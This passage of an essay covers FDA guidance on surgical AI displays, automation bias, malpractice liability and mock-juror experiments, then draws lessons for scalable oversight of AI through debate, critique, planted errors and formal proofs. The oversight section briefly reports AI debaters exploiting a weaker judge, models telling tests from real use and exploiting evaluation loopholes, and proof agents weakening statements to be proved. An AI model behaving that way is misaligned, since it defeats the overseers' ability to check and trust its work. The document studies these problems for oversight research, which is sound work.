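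The FDA defines automation bias, including errors of commission and omission, and argues that urgency increases it because people have too little time to consider other information. In the agency's view, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the independent review criterion. Covington and Cooley both report that the FDA has moved this discussion.

The difference affects what developers can sell without FDA review. Suppose a program uses only the patient's chart and recommends that a surgeon switch immediately from keyhole to open surgery. Its urgency makes it fail the independent review criterion, so it can't qualify for the new leniency towards single recommendations, though it might if urgency no longer counted. The FDA makes a similar distinction for lung transplants. Software can qualify if it estimates a patient's risk of death 90 days and one year after the operation,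 but not if it uses near-real-time measurements to predict death during the operation so that staff can act at once.

Cooley criticises the FDA for supporting its concern about automation bias with only one article, published by an aeronautics institute in 2004. Newer evidence supports a more cautious claim than the FDA's. In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, time pressure moved experts' estimates closer to the AI's but did not make them abandon correct answers more often.

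### What the clinician should see

For software to meet the independent review criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling describe the intended users and patients, the required input data, and how developers built and tested the software. Clinicians should be able to tell whether the test patients resembled their own, and whether the software performed differently across patient groups or wasn't tested in some of them. For each patient, the output should also show relevant details and any unknowns, such as missing or corrupted data. In one FDA example, a program suggests follow-up for people with chronic lung disease based on their daily step counts, and shows the doctor how many days have no data.

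Another FDA example is a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten hospitals or clinics. It fails even though it offers several options and nobody needs to decide quickly, because the clinician can't see which information it took from the patient's record or which factors most influenced its suggestions.

The FDA also warns against information overload. It advises developers to put the information most relevant to the decision first and make further detail available as appropriate. A margin device designed this way might show "positive" with a note that two of the eight readings had poor contact with the tissue. Its validation results might be on another screen. The FDA's recommendations do not include a probability for the individual case, so software could meet all of them and still give a single verdict.

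These recommendations apply to software whose developers want to avoid device regulation. A regulated device such as MarginProbe can show a surgeon much less information, because the FDA has already examined the evidence for it. That review can establish only how well the device performs across many patients, but the surgeon has to decide whether to believe a particular reading.

### What device review asks of a display

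The FDA's most detailed advice on displays for AI devices is in a draft guidance from January 2025. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that it was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA made finalising it a top priority for the next 12 months. An earlier FDA list had put it in the second tier, alongside guidance on the human-factors information that manufacturers submit. Even final guidance is not binding, but manufacturers can use it to see what reviewers will look for.

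In the draft, the FDA recommends that manufacturers show reviewers the display, including examples of its possible outputs, and explain how they chose any threshold. If users can change a threshold or turn off an overlay, as surgeons can with Claire, the manufacturer should explain how users can tell which setting is active and how it might affect their decisions. The labelling should state what the output means, its accuracy at each setting and its known limitations.

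None of this rules out a binary display. The draft includes a model summary for an invented product that screens heart recordings for "Disease X". The product reports that the disease is present or unlikely, or displays an error message if the recording is unsuitable. It advises further evaluation after a positive result and clinical judgement after a negative one. The FDA then shows how to explain the product's accuracy in plain language. If 200 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, the software correctly identifies 168 of them and wrongly flags 136 healthy people, so a positive result is right 55% of the time. That may be acceptable when a positive result leads to another test, but a surgeon who acts on a margin reading removes tissue.

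The output format also affects what a manufacturer has to prove. For a binary output, the FDA suggests measures such as sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value. For a continuous risk score, its suggestions include a plot of how well calibrated the score is. A company that displays a probability may therefore have to show that the probability is accurate, while one that displays only "positive" may not. This could give companies a reason to prefer verdicts, though the FDA does not discuss this incentive.

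Reviewers may also learn information about a device's underlying score that users never see. The FDA suggests measuring consistency by testing the same patient repeatedly and calculating how much the score varies. This could reveal borderline cases like the Paige Prostate slides whose verdict changed between scans.

The FDA is wary of devices that reject difficult inputs, which is relevant to proposals to withhold doubtful results. If a device discards images as "low quality" when they are just hard to interpret, its reported accuracy will be too high. Suppose it rejects 100 of 1,000 images and is right on 855 of the other 900. Its reported accuracy is 95%, but counting the rejected images as failures lowers it to 85.5%. The FDA recommends making this worst-case calculation. In an operation, the surgeon would still have to make a decision about each of the 100 rejected cases.

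In the draft, the FDA also warns that a poorly designed explanation or visualisation could "significantly mislead users", and asks manufacturers to test such features on the people who will use them.

### Whether anyone has to test wrong outputs

The FDA relies mainly on two kinds of test to learn how people use a device. Human-factors testing checks whether users can operate it safely, focusing on critical tasks, where a mistake could cause serious harm. Reader studies compare how well clinicians perform with and without the device. The FDA describes these studies as the usual main evidence for AI that aids decisions in medical imaging.

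The validation and usability advice in the FDA's draft does not ask manufacturers to show users deliberately wrong outputs and count how many they catch. Its closest advice is to assess the risks of user error in both normal and fault conditions. It also suggests that makers of complex devices could run a small clinical study of how users interpret the AI's outputs and what they do next. FDA reviewers can ask for more evidence about a particular product, so a manufacturer might still have to test users with wrong outputs.

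Usability testing could easily miss overreliance. The FDA wants to know whether users correctly understand and apply the information they receive. A surgeon who sees a false "positive" and cuts another slice, as the instructions direct, has used the device correctly and would pass a test of whether surgeons follow the instructions.

A reader study will include some cases the AI gets wrong, but an overall comparison can hide how readers respond to those errors, as it can in mammography. Manufacturers could fix this without a new experiment by reporting readers' performance on those cases separately. The Paige Prostate study included hundreds of readings of such cases. If the AI made too few errors for a useful estimate, the manufacturer could add more cases of the kinds it gets wrong. These tests could use recorded cases or a simulator, so nobody would have to mislead a surgeon during a real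 operation.

In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to assess their risks and evaluate them before sale. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the paper's plan to judge risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. A surgical tool's independence could be hard to rate if the surgeon formally makes the decision but has no time to check the tool's advice. The discussion paper would apply to a language model that explains a margin reading to the surgeon, but not to a conventional classifier that produces the reading.

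### Who is responsible for a wrong verdict

FDA approval does not settle who is responsible when a patient is harmed. In a malpractice case, the patient must show that the doctor fell below the standard of care, meaning the skill and care expected of a reasonably competent doctor in the same specialty. Hashimoto and colleagues write that there is little legal precedent on surgical AI, and that surgeons generally accept that they remain responsible for the patient.

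On their account, a surgeon who follows a flawed recommendation can be negligent if a reasonably prudent surgeon would have recognised it as wrong. Following such a recommendation is close to the definition of overreliance. Courts have held doctors liable for relying on faulty guidelines and diagnostic software, and judges have noted that doctors must verify critical information independently. A surgeon can weigh a margin device's verdict against other evidence but can't verify the reading itself.

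Cahill, Duffourc and Gerke (2025), in *The AI-enhanced surgeon*, take a more permissive view of systems whose reasoning is hidden. They argue that surgeons do not necessarily need to understand the basis of a recommendation during an operation, but do need to know that the tool works as promised. This is a reasonable standard for deciding whether to use a tool, since surgeons already depend on plenty of equipment they could not explain. It helps less in deciding whether to believe a particular result, because a tool that works as promised can still be wrong about a particular patient.

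Cahill and colleagues also expect AI tools with clear benefits to become part of the standard of care. A surgeon who overrode one would then need a good reason. Hashimoto and colleagues cite a survey of the public suggesting that clinicians who reject an AI's advice to depart from standard care are not necessarily safer from blame.

If the patient's record includes the device's verdict, a lawyer can easily see when the surgeon overrode it. About 76% of the positive results in the main MarginProbe trial were wrong, so a surgeon who overrode 100 of them at random would be mistaken about 24 times. The patients with a reason to sue would come from those 24, and each of their records would show a warning that the surgeon did not act on. If the surgeon obeys a false alarm, the patient loses some healthy tissue, which is less likely to lead to a lawsuit. Fear of liability could therefore push surgeons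 towards removing more tissue after every positive reading, even when they have good reason to think the reading is wrong.

A recorded score might help a surgeon defend some of these decisions. Leaving the tissue would look more reasonable if the reading was just over the threshold and the X-ray was clear, but it would be harder to defend if the reading was far above the threshold. A jury could not tell these cases apart if the record contained only "positive".

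If a surgeon relies on a negative verdict, closes the wound and leaves tumour behind, the protection that verdict offers could depend on the device's instructions. For example, a surgeon who ignored the label and used a clean Claire image to dismiss another method's finding would have trouble blaming the device.

Developers and hospitals can share liability. According to Hashimoto and colleagues, a developer may be liable for defective design, inadequate testing or failing to warn users about known limitations. A hospital may be liable if it does not vet a system properly or keeps using one that performs badly. Contracts between the two can shift some of the cost. Hashimoto and colleagues also propose certifying surgeons to use specific AI tools, with training on each tool's known failures and on when to override it. They suggest that surgeons tell patients beforehand what the AI will do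 and how the surgeon will check it. A surgeon who will have only a bare verdict and a few minutes to check it should be careful about how much checking to promise.

### How mock jurors judge doctors who overrule AI

Most malpractice cases settle out of court, so researchers have used invented cases to test public attitudes. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 participants read about a radiologist being sued for missing either a brain bleed or a chest abnormality. Some participants read a version with no AI, and the others read one of four versions in which the radiologist had used it.

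Participants judged a radiologist who missed an abnormality more harshly when the AI had found it, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* Telling them the AI's error rates reduced this effect. They were also less likely to hold the radiologist liable if the AI had missed the abnormality too. The radiologist made the same mistake in each version, so a doctor who shares an AI's error may be blamed less than one who overrules a correct AI.

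A second experiment tested whether the way a radiologist works affects malpractice risk. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a patient with a brain bleed that an AI had correctly flagged. The radiologist concluded that there was no bleeding, and the patient received a drug that breaks up blood clots and suffered permanent brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it once without the AI and again with it.

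Of the 142 participants who read the single-reading version, 106 (75%) decided that the radiologist had failed in their duty to the patient. When the radiologist read the scan twice, first without the AI's result and then with it, 74 of 140 (53%) did. The gap of about 22 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, though it could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 33. The experiment can't show whether participants were impressed by the independent first reading or by the extra effort, because no version had the radiologist read the scan twice with the AI's result visible both times.

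These participants read a short description and answered on their own, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and have to reach a verdict together. Nobody in either experiment judged a surgeon. The cases also involved missed disease, so the results are weak evidence of how jurors would treat a doctor who followed a false alarm and removed healthy tissue.

Even so, doctors may respond to the risk they perceive. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, warns that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients then bear the burden of unnecessary follow-up. Two of the radiologists in Kim's aneurysm study said much the same about their own practice. Some of what looks like automation bias in a hospital could be self-protection. A better display would not fix that unless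 it also helped doctors justify disagreeing.

Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's output might help surgeons legally as well as clinically. A surgeon could note which walls of the cavity looked suspicious, then take the device's readings and record the reason for any disagreement. But the note could also count against the surgeon as clear evidence of overreliance if it showed that they had planned to remove the correct tissue and dropped the plan after a false negative.

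## Lessons for people supervising more capable AI systems

People in other jobs, like surgeons, have to accept or reject a machine's answer before they can check it properly. A programmer might have an hour to approve ten thousand lines of code that an AI system wrote overnight, or a manager might have to sign an AI agent's report that another AI system is safe to release. In both cases, the reviewer has little time to judge the output of a system that has processed far more information than the reviewer can, and that may be better at the task. Bainbridge described much the same problem in factory control rooms in 1983.

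Scalable oversight methods let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. These methods matter during training as well as in use, because developers train many AI systems partly on people's ratings of their answers. If a rater approves a convincing mistake, the system may learn to make more like it, so the harm may spread further than when a surgeon accepts a false reading about one patient.

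### Giving the reviewer more than a verdict

In a debate, two copies of an AI system argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than either copy decides which is right. Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018, on the assumption that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. As with evaluative AI, the judge sees evidence on both sides, but in a debate each system is trying to win and to point out what the other has left out.

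A simpler method is critique, in which one AI system lists the faults in another's answer and the reviewer decides whether they are real. Keeping up with more capable systems is difficult, however. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that larger models are better critics but also write answers that are harder to criticise. It also cites a comparison of oversight methods across four games, in which debate did best at a given gap in ability between the supervisor and the supervised system, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

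Reviewers can also split a task into parts small enough to check. Someone who can't judge a whole legal argument may still be able to check whether each case it cites exists and supports the point. But some parts will still need judgement. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how much an experiment reveals about whether an AI agent is scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goals. Experts may disagree about that. Splitting the task still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody yet knows how often this holds for AI safety research.

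### What happened when people used these methods

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested how debate affects people's judgments. Across five experiments, 507 participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, such as supersonic aircraft. Some then read a debate between two copies of an AI system, while others saw a single AI adviser argue for one answer, and all of them chose again. The table shows how often they were right.

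| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Single AI adviser, one judge | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but the judges' initial accuracy was unusually low. Their final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing, since the percentages imply only 92 judges. The adviser was also easy to outperform, because it argued for the false statement half the time and a judge who always believed it would have been right on only half the questions. Most AI systems in use are right more often than that.

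Carro and colleagues calculated group votes by combining the judges' separate answers and giving more weight to the confident ones. When judges talked to one another after reading a debate, their accuracy did not improve (63.0% before the conversation and 62.2% after). A second opinion may be more useful when people form it separately, which might partly explain why adding a crew member did not help in Skitka's flight simulator.

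Confident judges were also right more often. People who had read a debate answered correctly 61.3% of the time, and 75.0% of the time when their confidence was at least 85 out of 100. But only 27.6% of answers were that confident, so a supervisor who relied on them alone would have had no answer to most of the questions. Using a weaker AI system as the judge is not a dependable alternative. After reading debates, one model's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, while a much smaller model's fell from 72% to about 48%.

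More material to check can also raise confidence without raising accuracy. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) paid 106 freelancers to judge an AI system's answers to 48 two-option questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The system was right 75% of the time, and the freelancers knew that it was right most of the time. They spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received a list of smaller questions, written by the same AI system, to help them check its answer. For a Lojban translation of "I could do nothing but cry", the list suggested looking up the two candidate words for "cry".

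Freelancers with the lists were right 73% of the time and those without them 74%, so neither group did better than someone who accepted every answer. After about 16 hours of research each, people in both groups were more confident in the system's answers, including the wrong ones. The lists may have contributed to this confidence. When the system was wrong, experts judged that at least one of the six questions on its list was likely to lead towards the right answer, but often fewer than half were. A reviewer who confirmed several correct details might have felt reassured about the wrong one.

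In a separate experiment with 192 people, Recchia and colleagues had half the participants read an AI system's arguments for both answers before questioning it in a chat. These participants were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. But when the AI's answer was wrong, participants who had read both sides did significantly better. The researchers had not planned that analysis, so the result needs replication. If it holds up, arguments for the other side help most when the AI is wrong, which is when overreliance does harm.

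### The cost of rejecting a suggestion

Reviewers may also let a mistake through because correcting it takes work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each participant saw ten tables, each with a suggested figure, and marked each figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had planted the errors. Half the participants also had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion.

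Participants who had to supply the right figure made fewer corrections and accepted more of the wrong suggestions. They also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was no lower, at 68% compared with 66% in the other group. That gap disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other differences between participants. In signal detection terms, the extra work seems to have made people more willing to accept suggestions without making them worse at telling correct suggestions from wrong ones.

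That shift matters when accepting a wrong output is worse than questioning a correct one. If a margin device gives a false negative, a surgeon who accepts it closes the wound, while one who questions it may wait for a frozen section. The experiment is cited in the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of evidence on advanced AI with more than 100 expert contributors.

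Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants did not improve their work. Whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong made no difference either, although ten correct suggestions may have encouraged the radiologists in the Dratsch experiment to trust their system. People who viewed AI less favourably caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but this is only a correlation, so making reviewers more suspicious might not help.

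The type of error made a much larger difference. Participants caught 82% of misspelt figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell of a table, but only 31% of errors they couldn't recognise without understanding the rules for counting emissions. A capable AI system makes few typing mistakes, so its errors are more likely to be the kind that reviewers miss.

### A verdict with a proof attached

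A yes or no can be safe to accept if a separate, reliable check has already confirmed it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Developers already test such libraries by fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any make it crash. Fuzzing can try only some of the possible inputs. Claude's proofs cover every input smaller than 64 megabytes for 239 of these tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

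The Russian technology site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that the proofs run to about 180 million lines. Nobody has to read them, because a small program called a proof checker checks every step and rejects the proof if any step does not follow. Kleppmann (2025), a computer scientist, argues in *Prediction* that it therefore doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject it and the model will have to try again.

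A proof check also needs no confidence score, because a proof either passes or fails. When a margin device displays "positive", the underlying confidence might be 52% or 98%. The absence of a proof is harder to interpret, because the program may contain a bug or the proof may just be too difficult to find. Anthropic has published some properties that Claude could not prove.

The checker confirms only that the stated property follows from the stated assumptions. Claude's proofs assume a simplified description of Linux and one type of processor, and they do not rule out other bugs in the libraries. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) shows how a formal statement can go wrong. An AI system had to formalize the claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The claim is false because 3ˣ⁺² = 9 × 3ˣ = 45. But the system added the condition that x is a whole number, and no whole number makes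 3ˣ equal 5. In logic, anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable and a checker would have accepted the proof.

Tolmach and Klaus, who write for a company that works on software verification, cite a study of an AI agent that translated graduate-level mathematics into a formal language. A computer accepted 89.5% of its statements as well formed, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statements it has to prove. Anthropic reduced this risk by taking properties from existing fuzz tests and proving that the compiled programs satisfy them. A person still has to check that each property is the right one, but that is far less work than reading the proof.

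Nobody can prove from a radiofrequency signal that an edge contains no tumour, and a frozen section, the nearest thing surgeons have to a separate checker, can itself be wrong. Supervisors of advanced AI face the same difficulty with many questions, such as whether a research plan is wise or an answer is honest, because nobody knows how to state these as properties that a computer could check.

### Where the comparison with surgery breaks down

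A surgeon can inspect the tissue, and the pathology report later shows whether the device was right. A supervisor who approves an AI system's assessment of another AI may never find out whether the approval was a mistake. If experts also disagree about the evidence, there is no agreed answer for scoring the system or the supervisor.

Surgeons also have knowledge that a margin device lacks. This kind of advantage may explain some of the more hopeful results in scalable oversight. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with an AI system did better than either alone. They concluded that the participants had probably helped by answering questions themselves when they knew something that was missing from the system's knowledge. That advantage will shrink as AI systems become more knowledgeable.

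A margin device measures a reflected signal, and its reading is the same whether or not the surgeon finds it convincing. The most important difference with a language model is that it produces the reasons as well as the answer, and training can favour whatever reasons reviewers find convincing, a problem researchers call judge hacking. Carro and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers trained AI debaters using a weaker AI judge. Accuracy in mathematics rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

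A model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, even if the model has no intention to deceive. Sun (2026) warns in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that such explanations can give people unjustified confidence. Questioning the model may not expose the problem either, because a competent deceiver would not contradict itself as readily as the AI did in the chat experiment by Recchia and colleagues. In that experiment, people answered correctly in 72 conversations although the AI's answer was wrong. In 40 of these, they had caught the AI contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or both.

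A more detailed margin display shows the surgeon more of the measurement, but extra detail from a language model may only make its answer more persuasive. Supervisors should therefore prefer evidence the model does not control, such as an original document, a test they ran themselves or a proof checker's result.

Good test results are also weaker evidence of how an AI model will behave in ordinary use than trial results are for a margin probe. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

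People supervising AI systems usually have more time to decide than surgeons do, which is one of their few advantages. Someone reviewing code can usually postpone the decision, run the program on new examples or ask several colleagues to judge it independently, while a surgeon can't keep a patient under anaesthetic for another day. Supervisors lose this advantage if they adopt the surgeon's time limits when they don't have to.

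### Rules for presenting a verdict

These experiments suggest several rules for both settings, although nobody has compared any of them with a bare verdict during real operations.

| Rule | Tested or proposed | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Show how strong the finding is | Tested outside surgery, with mixed results | Loan specialists did better with a verdict than with a score. Students recovered from slightly more wrong answers with probabilities, but this could be chance. |
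| Show where it is | Partly tested | A marked point helped pathologists find a very small cancer, but no group saw only the verdict. |
| Mark unfamiliar cases | Proposed | The nearest test is of selective prediction, which prevented unneeded treatments but not missed ones. |
| Add detail in proportion to the stakes | Proposed | People who had a written explanation opened fewer of the source documents. |
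| Make it easy to reject an output | Tested on data checking | Beck and colleagues found that extra work led people to accept more errors, though their overall accuracy did not fall. |
| Measure acceptance of wrong outputs using planted errors | Tested as a research method, proposed as routine practice | Researchers have used planted errors to measure overreliance in mammography and data checking. |

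A margin device could compare each reading with those its developers used to build it and warn the surgeon when none are similar. Likewise, an AI agent's supervisor could keep a record of the tasks on which people have checked the agent's work, and spend more time on requests unlike any of them.

A short calculation shows how much checking the stakes justify. Suppose an output is wrong with probability p, an extra check would catch a share c of the errors, and each uncaught error does harm H. The check is worthwhile if its cost is less than

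p × c × H

If 2% of outputs are wrong and checking catches half of those errors, it catches an average of one error per 100 outputs. Checking is then worthwhile whenever avoiding one error is worth more than the effort of 100 checks. Spending ten seconds on the location and strength of a margin reading would easily be worthwhile by that measure. For an AI system that suggests wording for an email, the verdict alone may be enough.

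Planted errors can provide the value of c. An organisation mixes some outputs it knows to be wrong with the real ones, counts how many its reviewers catch, and removes the rest before anyone acts on them. Hospitals would have to do this with recorded cases. The same count gives an estimate of how many real errors get through. If reviewers catch a share c of the planted errors and have found F real ones, the number they have missed is about

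F / c − F

If an organisation's reviewers have found 40 real errors and catch 82% of the planted ones, they have missed about nine real errors. This estimate assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants caught 82% of misspelt figures but only 31% of failures to understand the rules. If the organisation planted misspellings but the AI's real mistakes were failures to understand the rules, its reviewers would have missed about 89. Planted errors should therefore resemble the system's own mistakes, which supervisors can learn about only from cases where they later found out the truth.
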